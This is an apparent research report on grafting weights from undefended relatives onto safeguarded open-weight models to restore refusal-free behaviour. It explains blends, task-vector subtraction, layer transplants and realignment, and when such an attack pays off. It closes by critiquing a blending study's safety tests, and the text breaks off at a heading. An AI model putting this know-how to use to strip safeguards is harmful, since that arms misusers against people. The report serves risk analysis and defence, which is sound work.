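# Restoring harmful behaviour in safeguarded open-weight models by grafting weights from undefended relatives

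## What does it mean to graft weights onto a safeguarded model?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and change. Alibaba's Qwen, DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss are examples. Before release, developers usually train such a model to refuse harmful requests, and some also try to keep hazardous knowledge out of it. Because these safeguards are stored in the weights, anyone who downloads the model can try to undo them.

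Most research on undoing safeguards is about further training. Another method is to combine the safeguarded model's parameters with those of an undefended relative, a model that descends from the same original model but lacks the safeguard. This requires no training of the safeguarded model. In this report, a graft is any such combination, the recipient is the safeguarded model, and the donor is the model that supplies parameters.

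Combining models is common and mostly harmless. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) surveys a large literature in which people merge, for example, a mathematics model with a Japanese-language one, or repair a model that has lost its safety training. Most published experiments on grafting and safety add safe behaviour to a model that lacks it, so much of what we can claim about removing safe behaviour is inferred from experiments on adding it.

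### Weights, layers and the family tree

A language model is a neural network, a set of simple processing units ("neurons") arranged in successive layers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) defines a weight as the strength of one connection between neurons. Training adjusts these strengths whenever the model makes mistakes. Nearly all current language models are transformers, whose layers have two main parts. The attention part lets the model draw on the relevant earlier words of a text. The feed-forward part, or multilayer perceptron (MLP), then processes the representation of each word separately. Both parts are mostly large matrices of weights.

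A model can be treated here as a long list of numbers, each with a fixed position given by its layer, matrix, row and column. Two models with the same architecture have the same positions, so each weight in one has a counterpart in the other. The two values can be averaged, or one can replace the other.

Pretraining trains the network on an enormous body of text over weeks or months. It produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but tends not to behave like an assistant. Fine-tuning then trains the base model further on far less data and changes its weights comparatively little. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, as Bengio and colleagues note, so almost everybody starts from somebody else's base model. The models descended from one base model form a family tree, which includes the developer's chat version, later updates, outsiders' specialist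 versions and further versions of those. Each saved set of weights is called a checkpoint.

These trees can be large. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022) found 427 checkpoints on the public repository Hugging Face that were compatible with one small text model. Some relatives are undefended by design. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) counts thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. A base model is normally undefended because it predates refusal training, and a specialist version may have lost its safeguards by accident, since fine-tuning on harmless data can also erode them.

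### What the safeguards change

In refusal training, developers show a model examples of declining requests or reward it for declining, but the model keeps the knowledge needed to answer them. Unlearning aims to remove particular knowledge from a finished model, but it often falls short. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) cites findings that unlearning obscures hazardous knowledge without erasing it, and that fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples has broken state-of-the-art methods.

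Tamper-resistant training is an addition to either of these. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) defines its purpose as preventing attackers who have the weights from removing safeguards. One common approach simulates the attack during training and adjusts the model until the simulated attack is less effective. Results so far are modest. According to Casper and colleagues, dozens of steps of adversarial fine-tuning (a step is one small update of the weights) consistently undo ordinary safety fine-tuning and unlearning. Research on defences often reports that models withstand adversarial fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples, but when other researchers attack the defences, the best of them last only around several hundred steps. The two counts are not directly comparable, since one step can use several examples.

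Developers can also filter hazardous text out of the pretraining data, so that the model never learns it. This matters for grafts because, unlike with unlearning, the base model itself lacks the knowledge, and so do all its descendants by default. According to Bengio and colleagues, filtering gives ten times as much protection against adversarial fine-tuning as later defences do. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* disputes that missing knowledge implies resistance, and attributes the published result to the particular way the weights represent the model.

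The requirements for a donor model depend on the safeguard. To undo refusal training, the donor only has to lack the tendency to refuse. The requirements are much more demanding for unlearning or data filtering, because the donor must contain the missing knowledge and that knowledge must remain usable after the weights are grafted into another network.

### Three kinds of graft

The simplest graft is a blend, a weighted average of the two models at every address:

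θ_graft = λθ_safe + (1 − λ)θ_undefended

Here θ stands for all of a model's weights, and the interpolation weight λ is the safeguarded model's share of the blend. The result is the safeguarded model at λ = 1 and the undefended relative at λ = 0. If a weight is 0.30 in the safeguarded model and 0.10 in the relative, a blend at λ = 0.75 sets it to 0.25. The blend is a single model of the original size and takes no more compute to run than either original model.

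The next kind works with differences. Ilharco and colleagues define a task vector as the weights of a fine-tuned model minus the weights of the model it started from:

τ = θ_fine-tuned − θ_base

This list of differences is a record of what fine-tuning changed, and one can add it to another model of the same architecture or subtract it:

θ_graft = θ_safe ± ατ

The factor α sets how strongly to apply τ. Ilharco and colleagues call this factor λ, but this report already uses λ for something else. An attacker can add a τ taken from a relative whose fine-tuning taught the behaviour they want, or subtract a τ that is a safety vector, meaning the weight difference attributed to safety training.

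Ilharco and colleagues used subtraction to make a language model less toxic. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on toxic internet comments, computed the task vector, and subtracted it from the original model. The share of toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, while perplexity, a measure of the model's error in predicting ordinary text, rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. A random vector of the same magnitude had no such effect, so the result depended on the direction of the change. The same arithmetic could be used to subtract refusal, but this experiment does not show whether it would work as cleanly.

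Blending and subtraction overlap more than their names suggest. If the undefended relative is the base model from which the safeguarded model descends, then

λθ_safe + (1 − λ)θ_base = θ_safe − (1 − λ)(θ_safe − θ_base)

and the blend on the left is the same thing as subtracting a fraction of everything that fine-tuning added. The two operations come apart only when the vector comes from some other pair of checkpoints. Song and Zheng describe a harmless case of this. Researchers subtracted an English base model from its English chat version and added the difference to a model that had received extra pretraining in another language, and the conversational ability came across without further training.

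A layer transplant leaves most addresses alone and replaces the rest outright. For each layer l:

θ_graft(l) = θ_undefended(l) if l belongs to a chosen set, and θ_safe(l) otherwise

*Layer Swapping for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer in Large Language Models* (2024) introduced the method to combine a language specialist with a mathematics specialist, taking the top and bottom layers from the former and the middle layers from the latter. The paper also tested averaged layers where the two sets of layers met, on the intuition that a layer should not receive input directly from one with a different training history, but found no statistically significant benefit. It cautions that the specialists had received only brief fine-tuning and so had not diverged far from each other. *Rethinking the Multilingual Reasoning Gap with Layer Swap* (2026) applies the same operation, with one unbroken range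 of layers, to step-by-step reasoning specialists trained in different languages.

The pieces can be smaller than a layer. *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety* (2026) computes separate task vectors for the attention and MLP parts of every layer to transfer safety to a multilingual model. One can also view a transplant as a blend in which each layer's λ is either 0 or 1.

All of these operations require identical architectures. They also work far better between models fine-tuned from the same base model than between unrelated models, because fine-tuning moves weights only a short distance from their shared starting point.

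### What the attacker has and does

The attacker considered here has complete copies of the recipient and the donor, and can run and test both in private. The attacker does not train the recipient. Someone may have trained the donor earlier, perhaps at great expense and for an innocent purpose, but the attacker just uses the result. Input and output filters that a developer ships alongside the model don't matter here, since anyone who runs the model on their own machine can switch them off.

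A fine-tuning attack needs examples of the behaviour to be restored, though a small number can be enough. It also needs hardware that can compute updates for the whole model or for a small add-on to it, and some experience in choosing settings that keep the model working. A graft needs no training examples or updates. Its core is a single pass of element-wise arithmetic over two files, and Song and Zheng observe that dedicated toolkits let people merge models without deep expertise in the algorithms.

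Grafting requires no training, but finding a good way to combine the weights can still take work. Ilharco and colleagues chose their scaling factor by testing candidates on held-out data, and automated searches for good merging recipes can take hundreds of evaluations. Tse and colleagues argue that the computing power and expertise needed to serve the largest open-weight models concentrate their misuse among well-resourced actors. Grafting avoids fine-tuning but doesn't reduce what is needed to serve the model.

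Grafting also saves little money, because fine-tuning is already cheap. Casper and colleagues estimate that even a fine-tuning attack of thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Grafting therefore matters mainly for reasons other than price.

Grafts deserve attention because developers build and test tamper resistance mainly against fine-tuning. A defence that makes each training update less effective hinders fine-tuning, but it does not obviously hinder a graft, which involves no updates. Casper and colleagues list model merging among the interventions known to impair safety, and add that nobody has yet studied these interventions adversarially alongside tamper-resistant algorithms. Tse and colleagues include merging among the modifications that a developer's worst-case analysis has to cover.

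Only a few people need to be able to make a graft for many others to use it. Tse and colleagues sort potential misusers into four tiers, from ordinary users who never modify weights, through skilled developers and professional teams, to actors with resources comparable to the model developer's. They stress that the tiers interact, because a capable group can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result, which an ordinary user then only has to download.

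### When a graft is worth making

Suppose a developer publishes a base model together with a chat version that differs from it only in refusing harmful requests. An attacker who subtracted the whole difference would, by the identity above, get back the base model, which was already available for download. The same applies to unlearning when the checkpoint from before the unlearning is public. A graft is useful only if the safeguarded model has something that the undefended relative lacks, because otherwise the attacker can use the relative as it is.

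*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025), a study of blends between base models and their instruction-tuned versions, calls the public base model the "Safety Floor" and argues that any blend with it is at least as safe as the base model alone, so merging adds no new risk. This is sound where the two models differ in nothing useful, but too strong as a general claim. Instruction tuning also teaches a model to follow directions and finish tasks, and a blend that kept those skills but lost the refusals could be more helpful to a criminal than either original model. The study's safety tests cover toxic language and hazardous knowledge, but they don't measure whether a blend is better than the base model at carrying out a harmful request.

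The two models can differ much more than that. A recipient may have been trained extensively in reasoning, programming or the use of software tools after it diverged from the base model, with safeguards added along the way. The only undefended relative may be that base model or a third party's derivative of an older release. The attacker then wants the recipient's skill without its refusals. If the safeguard is unlearning, the attacker instead wants to combine the relative's hazardous knowledge with the recipient's greater ability to use it.

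Even then, the attacker could instead fine-tune the recipient directly for a few dollars. Grafting adds most to the danger when the recipient is clearly more capable than any undefended relative and its safeguard holds up well against fine-tuning. Few if any released models have such a safeguard today, but developing one is the stated aim of research on tamper resistance.

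## Why does a shared base model make weights interchangeable?

A graft pairs weights by position, so the result is useful only if the weights at a given position do the same job in both models. An identical architecture alone does not ensure this, but a shared base model usually does. Most of the evidence for the effect of a shared base comes from image classifiers and from merging for harmless purposes.

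### Why averaging unrelated networks fails

A hidden unit is a neuron between a network's input and its output. It multiplies each incoming number by an input weight, adds up the products, applies a function and passes the result on through its output weights. A common choice is ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero.

Take a network with one input x, two hidden units and one output. The units have input weights (1, −1) and output weights (1, 1), so the network computes

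f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) = |x|

One unit responds to positive inputs and the other to negative inputs. An input of 3 gives 3 + 0, and an input of −3 gives 0 + 3. If we swap the two units, the input weights become (−1, 1) and the output weights remain (1, 1). The network still computes |x|, because the order of addition doesn't matter.

Each of these two networks computes |x| exactly, but their average has input weights (0, 0) and output weights (1, 1), so it outputs 0 for every x. Unequal blends are less wrong. If the original network's share is λ, the blend computes |2λ − 1| · |x|, so at λ = 0.75 every output is half what it should be.

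Layer transplants can fail for the same reason. If the original network has output weights of (1, −1), it computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which equals x. Its swapped twin has input and output weights of (−1, 1) and also computes x. But a network with the twin's input weights and the original's output weights computes −x.

These examples are instances of permutation symmetry. If W₁ holds the weights leading into a layer, W₂ holds the weights leading out of it, and P is a matrix that reorders the layer's units, then replacing W₁ with PW₁ and W₂ with W₂Pᵀ leaves the network's output unchanged. Song and Zheng count (n!)^L equivalent versions of a network with L hidden layers of n units each. Two layers of ten units allow about 13 trillion. Training from random weights produces one of these orderings by chance, so two separately trained networks will almost never share one.

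Besides ordering their units differently, separately trained networks may also detect different features, and then no reordering will match them up completely. Song and Zheng describe research in which a barrier remained even after the units were aligned, because the typical size and spread of the units' outputs still differed between the networks.

### What fine-tuning leaves in place

When fine-tuning begins, every unit already has a role and a position, and each training step changes the weights only slightly. For two units to swap roles, their weights would have to reach each other's values. In the |x| network, the first unit's input weight would have to move from 1 to −1 in small steps, passing through or very near 0. There the unit outputs little or nothing, and the other unit cannot produce |x| alone. In a larger network, spare units may allow a swap that avoids this problem, but nothing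 in fine-tuning favours it. Song and Zheng describe the pretrained starting point as an anchor that ties each unit to a particular role.

Models fine-tuned from the same base also tend to stay close together. In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) compared image classifiers fine-tuned from one pretrained model with classifiers trained from random weights on the same images. They measured the straight-line (Euclidean) distance between the models' weights. On a set of clipart images, two fine-tuned models were 178 apart, while two trained from random weights were 822 apart. The difference was much smaller on chest X-rays, at 200 against 255, so how close the models stay depends on the task.

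A standard mathematical bound, which Song and Zheng reproduce, shows why distance matters. If L is the loss (the measure of error that training reduces) and K is a limit on how sharply the loss can curve, then

L(average of θ₁ and θ₂) − ½[L(θ₁) + L(θ₂)] ≤ (K/8) · ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖²

The possible damage from averaging grows with the square of the distance between the models. In the clipart experiment, the models trained from random weights were 4.6 times as far apart as the fine-tuned ones, so with the same K the bound allows about 21 times as much damage. The bound explains why closeness helps, but K is hard to estimate for a real network, so we can't use it to predict whether a particular pair will merge well.

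### The loss barrier

A more direct test is to build a series of blends between two models and measure the error of each. The loss barrier is the highest error found along the way, minus the average error of the two original models:

B(θ₁, θ₂) = max over 0 ≤ λ ≤ 1 of E(λθ₁ + (1 − λ)θ₂) − ½[E(θ₁) + E(θ₂)]

Here E is the error on a chosen set of test data. In the |x| example, with inputs of 1 and −1 and the average absolute error as E, both original networks have an error of 0 and the midpoint has an error of 1, so the barrier is 1. Two models with almost no barrier between them have linear mode connectivity (a "mode" is a solution that training has reached), and researchers describe them as lying in the same basin of low error. Song and Zheng use a slightly different definition, subtracting the higher of the two original errors instead of their average, which gives a smaller barrier when one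 model is much worse than the other.

The formula above follows Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*. They made two copies of an image classifier with identical random starting weights and trained both on the same images, but in different random orders and mostly with different random alterations to the images. For every network except the smallest, the worst blend of the two trained copies did no better than random guessing. The team then tried training a single network for a while before copying it. Copies of ResNet-20, a small image classifier, had almost no barrier if they had shared the first 3% of training. ResNet-50, a larger network trained on a much larger image collection, needed 20%. Copies made later also had less time to drift apart, so the team repeated the test on two of the networks with a full training run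 after the split and got indistinguishable results.

So a fairly short period of shared training is enough, though a shared random start alone is not. Fine-tuned versions of one base model share far more training than that, because they share all of pretraining. But Frankle and colleagues trained both copies on the same task, and fine-tuning usually introduces a new one.

Neyshabur and colleagues found no barrier between two classifiers fine-tuned from the same pretrained model, but clear barriers between classifiers trained from random weights, even when both started from the same random weights. The lack of a barrier between the fine-tuned classifiers is also better evidence about the order of units than the distances are. Blending matches units by position, so if many units had changed places during fine-tuning, the blends should have failed, as the average of the two |x| networks does.

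Two years later, *Model soups* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) showed that averaging models' weights could improve on the individual models. The team fine-tuned CLIP, an OpenAI model that relates images to text, 72 times on the ImageNet photograph collection with different training settings. The best single model classified 80.38% of test images correctly. A plain average of all 72 reached 79.97%, even though some of them were poor models. A selective average, which added a model only if accuracy on held-out images did not fall, reached 81.03%. Wortsman and colleagues note that selection helps to exclude models that large update steps during fine-tuning might have moved into a different basin.

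*Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) provides the main counterexample. It examined many copies of BERT, an early language model from Google, fine-tuned on the same data. The copies differed only in the order of the training examples and the random starting weights of a new output layer. On one task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, the models fell into two clusters, with almost no barrier within a cluster and large barriers between them. One cluster relied on whether the two sentences contained the same words, while the other was sensitive to syntax. Models near the centre of a cluster settled more firmly into it as training continued.

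A shared base model therefore does not guarantee a shared basin. The BERT result may overstate the problem for chat models, because their fine-tuning normally keeps the base model's output layer instead of adding a randomly initialised one. But refusal training changes how a model handles its inputs, so there could in principle be a barrier between a safeguarded model and its undefended relative.

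The choice of test data also matters. When Juneja and colleagues blended two models that both relied on word overlap, the blends had markedly lower loss than either original on a test designed to defeat that shortcut, although accuracy did not consistently improve. Behaviour on unusual inputs can therefore change along a line that has no barrier on ordinary ones. A low barrier on ordinary text is good evidence that a blend can still write and reason, but refusal has to be tested separately, and the next section covers the results of such tests.

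### Why weight differences add up

The absence of a barrier explains why one can blend two relatives. Adding task vectors needs a further explanation, because the sum of a base model and two task vectors does not lie on the line between the two fine-tuned models. A low barrier on that line is therefore little evidence of how well the summed model will perform.

The oldest explanation is that fine-tuning changes the weights so little that the network behaves almost linearly. For any smooth function, a small enough change in the inputs has an approximately proportional effect. Applied to the weights of a network f with input x, this gives

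f(x; θ₀ + τ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + τ · ∇f(x; θ₀)

where θ₀ is the base model, τ a task vector and ∇f the list of the output's sensitivities to each weight. If the approximation were exact, adding two task vectors would add their effects, halving a vector would halve its effect, and subtracting it would produce the opposite effect.

Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, tested this on CLIP. They fine-tuned the model separately on eight image tasks, then added all eight task vectors to the original model and, separately, to its linear approximation on the right-hand side of the formula. In the smallest version of CLIP they used, average accuracy rose from 48.4% to 71.4% in the real network but only to 57.1% in the approximation, so the linear part accounts for somewhat more than a third of the gain. In the largest version, accuracy rose from 64.4% to 85.1%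 in the real network and to 75.2% in the approximation, so the linear part accounts for about half.

Subtracting a task vector, however, made the linear approximation forget a task more fully than the real network. For the smallest model, accuracy on the unwanted task fell to 14.8% in the approximation and 24.0% in the real network, while each kept at least 95% of its accuracy on a control task. The approximation separates tasks more cleanly than the real network, even though it performs them less well. Near-linearity therefore partly explains why task vectors work, but they also rely on effects that the approximation leaves out.

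Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues propose a weaker condition, which they call weight disentanglement. A model has this property for two tasks if its output splits into separate parts:

f(x; θ₀ + α₁τ₁ + α₂τ₂) = g₀(x) + g₁(x; α₁τ₁) + g₂(x; α₂τ₂)

g₁ is zero for every input outside task 1, g₂ is zero for every input outside task 2, and g₀ is the original model's behaviour on everything else. Each task vector then changes the model's answers only on inputs from its own task. The functions need not be linear. In CLIP, the condition held well near the pretrained weights and broke down when the vectors were scaled beyond their full strength. It did not hold in a network with random weights, so pretraining must produce it.

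The definition nearly restates what it explains, since the paper points out that weight disentanglement is equivalent to the success of task arithmetic. The finding about pretraining is more informative and gives a second reason why a common base model matters. The idea is also difficult to apply to safeguards, because the definition assumes that the tasks involve different inputs, whereas refusing a harmful request and answering it competently are two responses to the same input. The theory therefore does not establish whether a safeguard can be separated from the skills around it.

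Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When Is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?*, went further and proved that task vectors work in a simplified transformer. Their model has one layer and one attention head (a unit that picks out relevant words), whereas current language models have dozens of layers with many heads each. Every task is a choice between two labels. Some tokens, the pieces into which a model divides its input, count towards one label and some towards the other. The label with more tokens is correct, and all remaining tokens are irrelevant.

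Under these assumptions, adding two task vectors provably yields a model that can do both tasks if the tasks are unrelated or aligned (learning one helps with the other). Subtracting a task vector provably removes its task and spares the other if the tasks are unrelated or contradictory (getting better at one makes a model worse at the other). Both results require the coefficients that scale the vectors to lie within certain ranges.

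Li and colleagues illustrated the difference in a small experiment on telling odd coloured digits from even ones. They made two tasks unrelated, contradictory or aligned by controlling how closely colour went with the answer in each dataset. With unrelated tasks, subtraction cut accuracy on the unwanted task to 50%, which is chance, and left the other at 95%. With contradictory tasks, the figures were 5% and 94%. With aligned tasks, subtraction failed, leaving accuracy on the unwanted task at 91% even at the best available setting. Subtraction should therefore work poorly against a safeguard if refusal is closely aligned with a skill that the attacker wants to keep. The team also reports a supporting test on Phi-1.5, a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, but the proof does not extend to networks of that kind.

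### How close do the relatives have to be?

The models discussed so far share exactly the same base model. An attacker may have only an undefended relative of an older release, built on a base model that the developer has since updated or replaced.

Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, studied a harmless version of this problem. Developers who update a base model normally have to repeat all the fine-tuning. The researchers instead subtracted an older base model's weights from those of its chat version and added the difference to the newer base model, with no training. They tried this with the 8-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 3.0 and 3.1. The scores below are percentages on tests of instruction-following (IFEval), school mathematics (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH) and general knowledge (MMLU).

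| Model | IFEval | GSM8K | MATH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 base model | 36.4 | 56.6 | 19.3 | 66.8 |
| Llama 3.1 base model plus the 3.0 difference | 83.3 | 79.8 | 29.9 | 65.1 |
| Llama 3.1 chat model | 80.5 | 86.5 | 50.3 | 72.9 |
| Llama 3.0 chat model | 76.6 | 81.1 | 28.8 | 64.9 |

Adding the difference made a base model that followed instructions poorly follow them slightly better than Meta's own chat version. It helped much less with competition mathematics, where the resulting model scored 20 points below the 3.1 chat model. On every test except instruction-following, the scores are within about a point of the older chat model's, which suggests that the difference carried over little beyond what the older fine-tuning had taught. The reverse experiment fits this reading. Adding the 3.1 difference to the 3.0 base model raised its MATH score from 17.3% to 44.7%, far above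 the 3.0 chat model's 28.8%.

Another experiment by Lin and colleagues more closely resembles a graft on a safeguarded model, because the recipient was a finished chat model. They fine-tuned the Llama 3.0 chat model separately on three languages and added each resulting weight change to the 3.1 chat model. On a multilingual knowledge test, the Turkish score rose from 27.7% to 43.2%, matching the fine-tuned 3.0 model. The Malagasy score rose from 27.6% to 32.3%. The Sinhala score fell from 33.0% to 32.3%, but the 3.1 model had already scored higher than the fine-tuned 3.0 model in that language. Fine-tuning for a specific language can therefore remain effective when transferred to a newer relative that has had extensive fine-tuning of its own. The tests did not cover refusals, so they don't show what happened to the recipient's safeguards.

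Transfers began to fail when the team used more distant relatives. They took five checkpoints from the pretraining of OLMo 2 7B, an openly documented language model, and fine-tuned each on the same mathematics problems. Three checkpoints came from the long first stage of pretraining on general web text, and two from a short second stage with better text and more science and mathematics. The final checkpoint scored 65.5% on GSM8K before any fine-tuning. Adding the weight changes from fine-tuning a checkpoint 6,000 training steps earlier raised its score to 77.1%, slightly more than the 75.5% it reached when fine-tuned directly. Adding the changes from the two earliest checkpoints instead lowered its score to 19.6% and 17.3%, destroying most of its existing ability.

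Lin and colleagues conclude that transfer works best when the two base models lie in one linearly connected region. This is plausible, but they infer the connection from the transfer's success and report no measurement of the loss barrier between the models. Distance between the models also cannot fully explain the results, because it is the same in both directions and transfer helped in only one. Adding the fine-tuning weight difference from the last first-stage checkpoint raised the final checkpoint from 65.5% to 70.3%, while the opposite transfer left the first-stage checkpoint at 24.0%, against 24.4% before. They also suggest that a more capable base model makes better use of transferred fine-tuning. If that holds for grafts in general, the most capable recipients would also be the easiest to modify this way, but five checkpoints of a single model are weak evidence for it.

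Further fine-tuning raised both models that had scored below 20% to nearly 79%, but this requires training the recipient after all.

### Realigning models that were trained separately

Two models with the same architecture but separate pretraining do not have their units in the same order. Reordering units does not change what a network computes, so one can try to rearrange one model's units to match the other's. Researchers call this re-basin because it aims to bring one model into the other's loss basin.

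An early method, Git Re-Basin, works through the network one layer at a time, reordering each layer's units to make the two models' weights as similar as possible while the neighbouring layers stay fixed. It repeats this until the order stops changing. Transformers are harder to align because their attention layers contain several parallel heads. A method that treats all the heads as one large matrix can mix units from different heads, which changes what the model computes.

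Rinaldi, Capitani and colleagues (2025), in *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release*, address this with a method that needs no data or training. They first pair whole heads by comparing the singular values of their weight matrices, which do not depend on the order of rows and columns. They then reorder the units within each pair. They also adjust the residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, so that both parts of the sum have the same order. Finally, they apply the rearrangement to a task vector from one model and add the result to the other model.

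They tested realignment on two versions of CLIP that had been pretrained separately on different datasets. On a task of reading house numbers, the receiving model initially scored 46.0%. Adding the task vector without realignment lowered its score by 22.0 points, while adding the realigned vector raised it by 3.6. On satellite images, realignment turned a 7.6-point loss into a 5.0-point gain. The gains were about 1 point or less on the other two image tasks and between 2.5 and 6.5 points on four text tasks.

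These gains are small. The fine-tuned source models scored well above 95% on house numbers and satellite images, so the transfer achieved at most about a tenth of the possible improvement. Most of the benefit came from avoiding damage. The unaligned house-number vector lowered the receiving model's score on an unrelated image test by 16.5 points, while the realigned one lowered it by half a point. Rinaldi and colleagues think better matching or a modest amount of data would recover most of what was lost.

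Earlier work gives some reason to expect that the recipient would keep its own strengths. *Transferring Learning Trajectories of Neural Networks* (2023) transferred the fine-tuning trajectory of a model pretrained on a tenth of ImageNet to one pretrained on all of it. The resulting model inherited the recipient's better generalisation. However, the paper's test of whether the transferred model lands in the right basin included some fine-tuning after the transfer.

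With the methods tested so far, separately trained models are much poorer donors than models from the same family. Those tests used networks far smaller than current chat models, and none involved refusals or hazardous knowledge. Some proposed defences deliberately break the correspondence between a released model and its relatives, and an attacker might use similar realignment methods to restore it.

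Realignment reorders a model's units but does not change the number of units, heads or layers, so it cannot overcome a difference in architecture. A model with 32 layers, for example, has no natural counterpart for each layer of a model with 48. All the experiments described here combine models with the same architecture, and whether a useful graft is possible between different architectures is still unknown. The nearest evidence concerns soft prompts, which are learned numerical inputs placed before a text to steer a model. Lin and colleagues cite studies that transferred soft prompts between models of different sizes, with difficulty, and between different architectures. Unlike a graft, however, a soft prompt does not change the recipient's weights.

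## What happens to safety when a safeguarded model is blended with an undefended relative?

The most direct evidence comes from *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, which blended chat models with the base models they came from. It mainly studied calibration, or how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Instruction tuning made every tested model overconfident, and mixing some of the base model back in reduced the overconfidence, often with a small gain in accuracy. Because blending also reintroduces weights that never had full safety training, the researchers tested the safety of the Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-2.5-7B blends.

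### Nine blends of two chat models

The team blended the base model (λ = 0) with the chat model (λ = 1) in steps of 0.1. For most results they used spherical interpolation (SLERP), which follows an arc between two sets of weights instead of a straight line. The arc is almost straight when the models are this closely related, and linear blends of Gemma scored about the same as SLERP blends on the capability tests.

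The study used two safety tests. ToxiGen is a collection of machine-written statements, some of them hateful, and a higher score counts as safer. WMDP is a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, so a lower score counts as safer. The table also includes the models' instruction-following scores (IFEval), which the study reports separately. All figures are percentages.

| λ | Gemma ToxiGen | Gemma WMDP | Gemma IFEval | Qwen ToxiGen | Qwen WMDP | Qwen IFEval |
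|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 43.2 | 56.2 | 19.4 | 60.3 | 60.8 | 29.4 |
| 0.1 | 43.2 | 57.2 | 20.9 | 59.3 | 60.8 | 31.6 |
| 0.2 | 43.2 | 58.0 | 26.6 | 58.6 | 60.7 | 35.5 |
| 0.3 | 43.2 | 57.8 | 35.5 | 58.0 | 60.8 | 40.7 |
| 0.4 | 43.3 | 58.6 | 40.7 | 57.8 | 61.5 | 44.9 |
| 0.5 | 43.3 | 58.8 | 47.5 | 58.5 | 62.1 | 51.4 |
| 0.6 | 45.9 | 58.7 | 48.2 | 58.2 | 62.3 | 53.4 |
| 0.7 | 54.6 | 58.5 | 55.5 | 58.3 | 62.5 | 55.8 |
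| 0.8 | 58.1 | 58.8 | 67.1 | 58.0 | 62.2 | 58.0 |
| 0.9 | 58.2 | 58.3 | 76.2 | 58.1 | 62.1 | 56.8 |
| 1 (chat) | 86.4 | 56.4 | 77.1 | 82.8 | 58.4 | 71.4 |

On ToxiGen, most of the safety loss happens in the first tenth of the way from the chat model to the base model. Gemma drops 28 points there, holds steady to λ = 0.8, and reaches the base model's level by the halfway point. Qwen drops 25 points and then stays flat, with all nine blends scoring slightly below the base model.

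WMDP scores hardly change, which is unsurprising because the chat models score about as well as their base models. Instruction tuning had not removed the knowledge, so blending had nothing to restore, and the result is little evidence about models that have undergone unlearning. Most blends score slightly higher than either original, by up to about 2 points. The blends also did slightly better on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, so the rise is probably not specific to hazardous subjects. Still, the higher WMDP scores and the Qwen toxicity scores mean that the study's claim that no blend is less safe than the base model is not quite true of its own results.

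### Is safety really lost in the first tenth?

The Gemma result appears to show that safety is far more fragile than the skills that make a chat model useful, though there are good reasons to doubt this. At λ = 0.9, the blend follows instructions almost as well as the chat model and solves 55.1% of hard competition problems, compared with the chat model's 55.8%, but it loses about two thirds of the chat model's ToxiGen advantage over the base model.

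Some skills also decline abruptly near λ = 1. Over the same step, Qwen's score falls from 71.4% to 56.8% on instruction-following and from 49.0% to 35.8% on hard mathematics. Llama-3.1-8B, which the team did not test for safety, falls from 73.0% to 39.2% on instruction-following. The models' accuracy on multiple-choice tests of knowledge and reasoning changes by only a couple of points. Qwen's lower toxicity score might partly reflect its reduced ability to follow instructions. Only Gemma shows a large loss of measured safety with its other skills intact.

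Some of the scores also look unreliable. At λ = 0.6, the spherical blend of Qwen scores 53.4% on instruction-following and the linear blend scores 32.7%, although the two are within 0.2 points on both BBH (a set of difficult reasoning tasks) and MMLU-Pro. Their weights should be nearly identical, so a 20-point gap suggests that they were tested differently, perhaps in how prompts were formatted or where answers were cut off. If the developers' original chat models were also tested differently from the merged files, that could create a jump at exactly λ = 1. This is a guess, and Gemma's instruction-following scores change smoothly, which is evidence against it for that model.

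The bigger problem is that the ToxiGen score may measure how well a model recognises hate speech, while the study describes it as a test of generative toxicity, i.e. of what a model writes. ToxiGen's creators built it for detecting hate speech, and the team ran all its evaluations with the LM Evaluation Harness, a program whose standard ToxiGen task has the model judge whether a given statement is hateful and marks its yes-or-no answer. Gemma's scores fit that version of the test. They stay at exactly 43.2% from λ = 0 to λ = 0.3, as they would if the model gave the same answer to every statement and that answer was right 43.2% of the time. Always giving the other answer would score 56.8%, which is not far from the 58% of Gemma at λ = 0.8 and 0.9 and of nearly every Qwen blend.

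On a yes-or-no test, a gradual change in a model can cause a sudden change in its score. Suppose a model's leaning towards "yes" is +1 for every hateful statement and −1 for every harmless one, plus a constant bias b, and the model answers "yes" whenever the total is above zero. With b = 0.9, every answer is correct. If blending raises b to 1.1, the model calls every statement hateful, and its accuracy drops to the share of statements that really are, even though it still separates the two kinds of statement equally well. Refusal is also a choice between two kinds of answer, so it too could disappear suddenly, or persist through much of the blending and then disappear. The ToxiGen curve doesn't show where that would happen.

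Neither test includes requests for help with something dangerous, so a blend that scores 58% on ToxiGen could refuse every request for help with a weapon or comply with all of them.

### One bad model, or several good ones?

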